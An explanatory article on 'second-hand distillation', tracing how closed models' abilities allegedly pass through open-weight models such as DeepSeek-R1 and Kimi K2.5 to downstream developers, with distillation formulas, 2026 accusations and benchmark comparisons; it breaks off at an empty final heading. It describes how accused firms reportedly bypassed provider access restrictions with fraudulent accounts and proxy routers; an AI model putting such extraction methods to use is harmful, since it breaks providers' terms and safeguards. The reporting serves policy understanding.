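# Second-hand distillation: how capability passes from closed AI models through open-weight models to everyone else

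## What is second-hand distillation?

Second-hand distillation is the transfer of a closed AI model's abilities to a new model through an intermediary model whose weights anyone can download. The intermediary learned partly from the closed model, and the new model learns from the intermediary or is built from it. This matters because developers of closed models generally forbid others, in their terms of service, to train competing models on their outputs. Customers accept those terms when they open an account, but the people who build the new model never query the closed one and have not opened an account.

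Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and says that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic also accuses three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, and warns that the risk multiplies if the resulting models are open. Anthropic has a commercial stake in that complaint, but the mechanism behind its warning does not depend on whether the accusation is true.

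### Weights and access

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

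The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send text to the model and get text back through an app or a programming interface (API), and the developer can log what they ask, limit their use or cut them off. An open-weight model comes as a file. Anyone who downloads it can run it on their own machines, read every probability it computes and change the weights. The developer usually keeps the training data private, so the origin of an open-weight model can still be unclear.

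### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The older form of distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, assigns to each example. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* because the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain information that a label such as "BMW" leaves out. For example, an image classifier may give only a tiny probability to a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot.

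Often the teacher is so confident that the interesting probabilities are nearly zero and barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them:

$$P^{(T)}(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score (the logit) for option $i$, the sum runs over all options $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a language model is given the text "The capital of Australia is" and scores Canberra at 4, Sydney at 2 and Melbourne at 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At $T=2$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Raising the temperature keeps the options in the same order but gives Sydney and Melbourne more of the probability.

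In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(y,\,P^{(1)}_{\text{student}}\right)$$

- $P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}$ and $P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}$ are the two models' probabilities at temperature $T$.
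- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part.
- $y$ is the known correct answer, and $\mathrm{CE}$, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary penalty for giving it too little probability: minus the logarithm of the student's probability for $y$ at temperature 1.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitation counts against correctness.
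- $T^2$ is bookkeeping. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the soft probabilities by about $1/T^2$, and the factor restores it.

For a language model, training adds up the divergence over every token position in a text.

The gain can be large. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' big network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the big one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised one bias value, which they tuned on the test set. It could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the big network gave to other digits.

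### Learning from the teacher's text

The other form needs no probabilities. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning traces if the teacher displays them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the student to predict each token of the stored answer from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

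where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before it, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns. The formula is what remains of the divergence once the teacher's distribution has collapsed to the one token that it happened to write, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

In the Canberra example, a student that learns from text sees only "Canberra" and learns nothing about Sydney. If the developer asked a thousand times, Sydney would turn up in roughly 117 answers and the student could learn the proportion. For this reason *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines Lab, which sells model-training services, treats sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on text has the same objective in the end as training on the probabilities.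 But most long passages appear only once in real training sets, so the developer needs many queries to get information that the probabilities would have given at once.

The text route is still easy to set up. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trained students on 4,000 teacher answers, without access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or training data. It froze the students' original weights and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

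### What an API withholds

Someone with open weights can use either method. Someone with only an API usually has to make do with text, for several reasons.

The first is that the API returns few probabilities or none. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, a customer can request log probabilities for output tokens, with at most 20 alternatives at each position, and support varies by model. A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so this covers only the top of the distribution. In practice customers may get less. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while requests to GPT-5.2 for two or more failed. Another quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. These are users' tests, and the behaviour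 seems to have changed from week to week.

Comparing two models' probabilities token by token also requires both to split text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest closed teachers usually offer neither the full distribution nor a shared tokenizer. Open-weight teachers provide the full distribution, but a student from a different model family still has to work around the tokenizer mismatch.

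Closed developers also typically hide their models' full reasoning traces from users, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. The brief describes these traces as a prime target for unauthorised distillation. Whoever runs an open-weight model sees every token it writes, including its reasoning.

The last restriction bears on a method that has become important in the past few years, on-policy distillation. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has a known weakness: the student practises only on situations that the teacher got itself into. If it makes an early slip that the teacher never makes, it ends up somewhere its training did not cover, and errors compound. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice lands in. On-policy distillation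 has the student play and the teacher grade each move:

1. The student writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. The developer runs that answer through the teacher, which does not write anything but computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. The difference between the student's log probability and the teacher's, token by token, becomes a penalty.
4. The developer updates the student to reduce the penalty, and the student writes again.

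The OpenAI interface does not offer the second step, since it reports probabilities for the model's own output and not for text that a customer supplies. With open weights, this step takes a single small computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the team behind Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning on teacher text brought a student to 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Adding reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from whether its final answers are right, raised the score to 67.6% and used 17,920 hours of processor time. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and used 1,800 hours. AIME'24 has only thirty problems, so the tenfold difference in processor time is better evidence for on-policy distillation than the seven-point difference in scores.

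Recent work has weakened the rule that API access to a teacher permits only fine-tuning on its text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025), the student writes its own answers, a second network learns to tell them from the teacher's, and the student earns a reward for answers that pass as the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and another OpenAI model as judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 52.1 and the teacher scored 51.7. The student had already scored 50.0 before this training, so the test barely separated the two models to begin with.

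*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) turns the differences between teacher and student answers into a checklist for each prompt and rewards the student for meeting it. On four sets of competition problems, a small Qwen student averaged 15.6% before distillation, and the teacher averaged 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's score to 17.3%, on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%, and the checklists, which use only the teacher's text, raised it to 45.9%. These results were reported by the method's own developers, but if they hold up, withholding probabilities protects a closed model less than it seems to.

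### The chain

Suppose there are three firms. Alder sells access to a closed model through an API, on terms that forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. Birch opens accounts anyway, collects a few hundred thousand answers, fine-tunes its own model on them and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. Cedar, a start-up that has never dealt with Alder, downloads Birch's model. Birch's model is the intermediary and Cedar is the downstream developer. The transfer from Alder's model to Birch's is the first step, and the transfer from Birch's model to Cedar's is the second. If Cedar publishes its weights too, a third step can follow.

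Cedar has several things it can do with the file:

| What Cedar does | What the result takes from Birch's model |
|---|---|
| Runs it unchanged | Everything; it is the same model |
| Fine-tunes it on Cedar's own data | Its weights, somewhat altered |
| Merges it with another model of the same architecture, for instance by averaging the two sets of parameters | A blend of both parents' weights |
| Compresses it, by storing the parameters less precisely or deleting some | Its weights, reduced |
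| Uses it as a teacher for a different model | Its text or its probabilities, and none of its weights |

A fine-tuned, merged or compressed version of Birch's model descends from it by weights, because its parameters began as Birch's parameters. A model that Cedar trained on the text or probabilities that Birch's model produced descends from it by outputs. Cedar copies no parameters, and the two models need not share a size or design. The idea of descent by outputs rests on Hinton and colleagues' proposal to treat a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the parameters that implement it.

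A model can have one parent by weights and another by outputs. The students that Ye and colleagues trained have weights from Qwen or from Meta's open-weight Llama family, and learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. A family tree that recorded only weights would leave out GPT-5-Chat. Similarly, if Cedar fine-tunes Birch's model, the result descends by weights from Birch and by outputs from Alder, although Cedar has distilled nothing. It still counts as second-hand distillation, because Cedar has gained what Birch took from Alder, and Cedar never queried Alder's model.

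Cedar has better access to Birch's model than Birch had to Alder's. Cedar can read the model's full probabilities and reasoning traces, and can use it to score the attempts its student model generates. But the probabilities are those of Birch's model, not Alder's, and Cedar can't extract an ability that Birch's model failed to pick up from Alder's.

A related route uses published data instead of an intermediary model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that developers often publish their distillation datasets, so Cedar might train directly on a public file of answers from Alder's closed model without querying that model itself.

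The usual categories of distillation fit this chain badly. The Frontier Model Forum calls distillation authorised when it happens within one company or uses an open model under a permissive licence. It calls distillation adversarial when, typically, it relies on covert access and breaks the provider's terms. By these definitions, Birch's step is adversarial, but Cedar's looks authorised even though it draws on the same abilities.

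The permissive MIT licence lets Cedar use, alter, sell and redistribute the model. The main condition is that the copyright and licence notice stay with it. The licence does not require Cedar to ask how Birch trained the model or to impose restrictions on its own customers.

Alder may object to this, but it is unclear whom its restriction can bind, or whether anyone can still tell where Cedar's model came from by the time it is on sale.

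## Which chains through open-weight models are documented?

Public records cover the second step of several chains well but contain little about the first. A developer who distills a closed model against its terms has good reason to keep quiet about it, so most public information on the first step comes from the companies that complain and from the US government. The second step usually breaks no rule, because the intermediary's licence allows it, and developers often describe it in the paper or announcement that presents the new model.

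### The accusations of 2026

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security essay that argues for sanctions. When DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

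A year later, in February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically, and had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates this accusation to 12 February and a similar one from the White House to 23 April.

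On 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about one percent of the total.

The exchanges also served different purposes. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. They also asked Claude to write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot's accounts focused on reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use, while MiniMax's focused on tool use and multi-step coding tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly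 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He cited information the government held. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

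On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge as lacking evidence and legal backing (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too closely for distillation to explain them, and that many US companies distill Chinese models.

The timing argument has some merit for K3, but less than the ministry suggests. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. That is almost certainly too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but long enough to collect answers and add a final round of fine-tuning. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, it probably did so late, on top of a model that was already strong. The ministry's point about US companies is correct for at least one, Thinking Machines, which had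 acknowledged it twelve days earlier.

The broadest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the allegations company by company:

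| Company | Closed models it allegedly queried | What it allegedly used them for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini 2.5 previews, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 and a long list of others | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) and Kimi K3 (from Fable 5) |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet and Opus, the coding tool Claude Code, Gemini | M2 |
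| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 variants | Coding and multi-step tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim that the government knew of the campaigns, not that it directed them. None of the six companies answered the outlet's request for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and on 9 September the commerce ministry rejected them as groundless in fact and law, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

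The advisory goes further than Anthropic's February post because it connects particular closed models to particular student models. But two of its most striking details, MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new Claude model and the prompts that ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, were already in that post, and the public cannot tell whether the agencies confirmed them independently.

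The DeepSeek entry also lists models that came out after the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model that SecureWorld lists, a month later, and Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came after that. Only the older GPT-4 variants in that row could have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek published further versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may mean those.

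In the exchange with peer reviewers that accompanies the R1 paper in *Nature* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that its base model had trained on web text, which could include answers written by OpenAI's models. If it did, some of OpenAI's output reached R1 without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI for it.

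### How much of the output entered training?

Most of the evidence against Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek consists of logs held by their accuser, Anthropic. Logs are good evidence of who asked for what. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect any of this, but the claims are specific enough that publishing false ones would be risky.

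Anthropic's logs don't show what happened to the answers after they left its servers. Whoever collected 3.4 million exchanges might have trained on nearly all of them, discarded most as duplicates and failures, or used some to test a model rather than train one. The count is also harder to interpret because Anthropic says that the proxy services that resell access mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, but does not explain how it separated them. It gives no estimate of how many outputs entered anyone's training data.

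MiniMax is the strongest of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. This links the queries to a particular training effort, but only by timing, without a record of the data used.

Public papers fill part of this gap, because in them the people who trained the student describe what they did. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and its findings appeared in November 2026 in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Three of the papers show the range:

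- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result.
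- In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model.

These papers provide details missing from the logs. The Shanghai researchers identify the teacher and student models and give the size of the training set, so readers don't have to trust an accuser. The papers provide less evidence of what happened next. Reuters does not report that anyone outside these projects built on the resulting models, so the papers document the first step of a chain but no known second step. The Alibaba paper comes closest to documenting a link to other developers, because a great many of them fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen models, but it covers only some smaller Qwen models and is not evidence about every Qwen release.

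The review also does not show that distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the Just Security essay, the author, who wants sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

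The remaining evidence comes from the models' own output. The Russian outlet The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude circulated after the model's release. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its responses. K3's training data therefore probably included text written by or about Claude. The evidence does not show which Claude model was involved or how much text there was. It also does not show that Moonshot obtained the text from Anthropic, since conversations with Claude are also on the open web and in published datasets.

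### Building on open weights

DeepSeek produced one of the clearest examples of the second step. Along with R1, it published six smaller models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, which it made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text that R1 generated. If R1 learned from OpenAI's models, the smaller models indirectly did too. DeepSeek developed both the intermediary and the downstream models, and it described the procedure in its own paper.

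The s1 project, a Stanford-led academic effort, moved from a closed teacher model to an open one. The researchers made their first model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's closed Gemini. For s1.1-32B, they kept the questions but took the traces from R1. The original s1-32B was therefore distilled directly from a closed model. s1.1-32B is an example of second-hand distillation only if R1 itself inherited something from a closed model, which DeepSeek denies.

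Thousands of less prominent models build on Chinese weights. Commentators most often cite Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models, which rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These figures appear in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm with investments in AI. Sequoia credits them to a report by ATOM (American Truly Open Models), a project that tracks the use of open models and campaigns for more American ones.

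The 69% is a share of new derivative models, not of users, revenue or commercial products, so an enthusiast who publishes twenty variants may count for more than a company that runs one Qwen model for millions of customers. It also tracks descent by weights, so a model that learned from Qwen's text but wasn't built on its weights would not raise it. The figure doesn't show that 69% of new derivatives carry capability from closed American models. According to The Next Web, the agencies date Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, long after earlier versions of Qwen became available to fine-tune.

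Evidence on named Western products is less complete. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. It also cites a July 2026 social media post in which DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said that the delivery company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Of these two examples, only Composer 2 is a new model, like Cedar's product.

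Sequoia goes further, writing that most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere, but it cites no source. Price would be one reason to use them. According to Fortune, a million output tokens cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4.

### The case of Inkling

The most informative public account of a second step concerns Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. The company, which also wrote about on-policy distillation, is led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence similar to MIT, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and handles text, images and audio.

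Thinking Machines trained Inkling in stages:

1. It pretrained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict what comes next. Because Inkling started from scratch, none of its parameters began as Kimi's.
2. It then ran a first round of SFT on "synthetic data generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". The purpose was to "bootstrap" the training that followed.
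3. Most of the remaining compute went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks in environments that were partly synthetic and partly made by people.

The company says it used only "a small fraction of compute" on the second stage, but compute is a poor measure of influence. Fine-tuning passes a fixed set of examples through the model a few times, whereas reinforcement learning requires the model to write millions of new answers. Fine-tuning would therefore take much less compute even if it mattered a great deal.

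It may matter because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does some of the time. A freshly pretrained model continues text and seldom works through a long problem or calls a tool correctly. A few examples of each can make the later training far more productive.

However, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning. Much of its final ability therefore came after it was trained on synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Inkling also outscores Kimi K2.5 on several tests, so it did more than copy that model. Measuring how much the synthetic data contributed would require training Inkling again without it, and the release describes no such run.

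The company also leaves out other details of the second stage. "Including" means that there were other open-weight teachers, which the company does not name. It does not say how many examples there were, what share came from Kimi, or whether the data contained Kimi's reasoning traces or only its answers. During reinforcement learning, two automated graders scored Inkling's responses, one against a checklist and the other by verifying factual claims. Inkling could also have picked up preferences from the models behind these graders, which the company does not identify.

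Inkling's model card, unlike the announcement, does not mention Kimi. It lists the data sources as public data, data from third parties, and "synthetically generated or augmented" data, so a downstream developer who read only the card would not learn that a Chinese model had helped to train Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) and Fortune both reported the use of Kimi K2.5, but the company's own statement remains the best evidence because the company had little reason to invent the detail.

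The chain can continue past Inkling. Thinking Machines offers the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its customisation service, and anyone can download the weights. The company also recommends Inkling-Small, a lighter model that went through the same post-training process, for "generating synthetic data for other models". Training another model on that data would add a third step to the chain.

### Does the chain reach back to Claude?

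Sequoia uses Inkling to illustrate a route from Western closed models, through "alleged unauthorized foreign extraction", to Chinese open weights and back into Western training. The word "alleged" is necessary because Claude's link to Kimi K2.5 is weaker than its link to Moonshot.

Moonshot released K2.5 in late January 2026, about four weeks before Anthropic published its accusation. Anthropic gives no start or end date for Moonshot's campaign and refers only to "Kimi models". The agencies say Moonshot's activity was under way by mid-2025, which leaves at least half a year in which Claude's answers could have gone into K2.5. However, SecureWorld lists K2 and K3 as Moonshot's student models, but not K2.5.

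The K2 allegation does not automatically apply to K2.5, because Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to pretrain K2's base model, the version that exists before fine-tuning. If Moonshot used GPT-4o's answers to fine-tune K2, they would have shaped the finished K2 but not its base model. There is circumstantial evidence that K2.5 may have learned from Claude, however, because computer vision was among the capabilities that Moonshot's accounts sought from Claude, and K2.5 added images to K2's text-only abilities.

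It is plausible, and perhaps likely, that K2.5 learned from Claude, but nobody has published evidence of it. Even with such evidence, the last step of the chain would be uncertain, because the particular K2.5 answers that Thinking Machines used may not have drawn on anything K2.5 learned from Claude.

None of the chains at issue in the 2026 dispute has been proved from end to end, but an older and smaller one has. In 2023 academic researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and published the result as Vicuna. Other researchers then built LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on Vicuna's weights. Both teams described their methods, so LLaVA's descent from ChatGPT through Vicuna is not in doubt. LLaVA is not a pure case of second-hand distillation, however, because its developers also had GPT-4 write some of their training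 data.

| Chain | Evidence for the first step | Disputed? | Evidence for the second step | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT → Vicuna → LLaVA | Vicuna's developers describe it | No | LLaVA's developers describe it | No |
| OpenAI's models → DeepSeek-R1 → R1's six distilled models | OpenAI's memo; the agencies' advisory | Yes, by DeepSeek | DeepSeek describes it | No |
| OpenAI's models → DeepSeek-R1 → s1.1-32B | As above | Yes, by DeepSeek | The s1 researchers describe it | No |
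| Claude → Kimi K2.5 → Inkling | Anthropic's logs for Moonshot, without dates or the name K2.5 | Yes; Beijing rejects such claims | Thinking Machines describes it | No |
| Claude or GPT → a Kimi model → Composer 2 | Anthropic's logs; the agencies' advisory | Yes, by Beijing | Fortune reports it | Not in Fortune's report |
| Claude Fable 5 → Kimi K3 | Kratsios's statement; the agencies' advisory; K3 calling itself Claude | Yes, by Beijing; researchers note the lack of evidence | No named product | – |
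| GPT-4 and GPT-4o → smaller Qwen models | Alibaba's researchers describe it | No | ATOM counts Qwen derivatives in general, not those of these models | – |
| o1 → a version of Qwen2.5-72B | The Shanghai researchers describe it | No | None reported | – |

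## How much capability survives each step?

To measure how much one model learned from another, researchers have to train the same student with and without the teacher and compare the results. Neither Moonshot nor Thinking Machines has published both runs for Kimi K2.5 or Inkling, so the evidence comes from other experiments. Most of these use an open-weight teacher, which makes them closer to the second step of the chain, from open-weight models to everyone else, than to the first, from closed models to open-weight ones.

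### A teacher against practice alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports such a comparison. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. One copy learned by SFT from 800,000 samples of R1's output. The other learned without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt, along with the scores of R1 itself and of a much smaller Qwen student trained on the same samples.

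| Test | R1 | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics, easier) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 16.9 |

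The distilled 32B model has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1, and it beat the version trained without a teacher on every test. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between that version and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA. This is a fairer measure than the distilled model's share of R1's AIME score, which was 91%, because the same Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME without R1.

The smallest student's results suggest that knowledge is harder to pass on than a way of working through problems. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%.

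Whether distillation beats reinforcement learning also depends on the reinforcement-learning recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for the same Qwen model. After training with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning recipe from another team, the model averaged 93.6% on reasoning problems, while a version distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%. A version trained with a different reinforcement-learning recipe, probably on questions that were too easy, averaged 85.1%. The two reinforcement-learning recipes differ by 8.5 points, far more than the 2.2 points between DAPO and distillation. All three scores are high, though, so the test may be too easy to show a gap like the one on AIME.

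The two papers also report different results for small models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A later run with a 7B Qwen mathematics model reached 22.3%, while a different 7B Qwen model that learned from R1 reached 55.5%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that reinforcement learning did better than distillation for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but its distillation results also depended on the data. The smallest student improved only when the teacher answered a harder set of questions. Distillation doesn't seem to produce consistently higher final scores. Its lower training cost is more dependable, because the student doesn't need to find good solutions by trial and error.

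Gains on mathematics can also come with losses elsewhere. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models on a broad set of mostly Chinese tasks. The Qwen students improved by 1.63% overall and the Llama students by 2.65%. But the 8B Llama and the 14B Qwen became worse at understanding text, extracting information and writing, and the 70B Llama became worse at planning tasks. A downstream developer who wants a general assistant may gain little from a teacher's mathematical reasoning.

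### What a thousand examples can do

Collecting 800,000 samples is beyond many downstream developers, but a much smaller set can have an effect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, needed students with known teachers to test a method of identifying a model's teacher, and they published the students' scores. They combined four small students, three open-weight teachers and two sets of questions, which made 24 distilled models. Each student learned from about 1,000 answers, cut off at 2,048 tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B, the percentages on MATH-500 were:

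| Teacher | Training data includes reasoning traces? | Questions from OpenMathInstruct-2 | Questions from s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 43.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 51.0 | 53.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its best student, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 68 more of the 500 problems after distillation than before, which is far too many to be luck. Some of that gain probably has little to do with the teacher's ability. Qwen2.5-3B had only been through pretraining, and a thousand worked solutions from any competent model would teach it to answer questions in an orderly way. The three points it gained from Llama-3.3-70B give a rough estimate of that effect.

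The figure of 53.4 is also a favourable case. Rawat and colleagues kept only the 19 students that improved on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In four of the five cases they dropped, a small Llama student learned from GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B, so neither reasoning teacher helped that student on both tests. On GSM8K, the best Qwen2.5-3B student rose only from 75.8% to 80.0%. A thousand examples can transfer a useful amount of ability, depending on the student.

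### What reasoning traces changed

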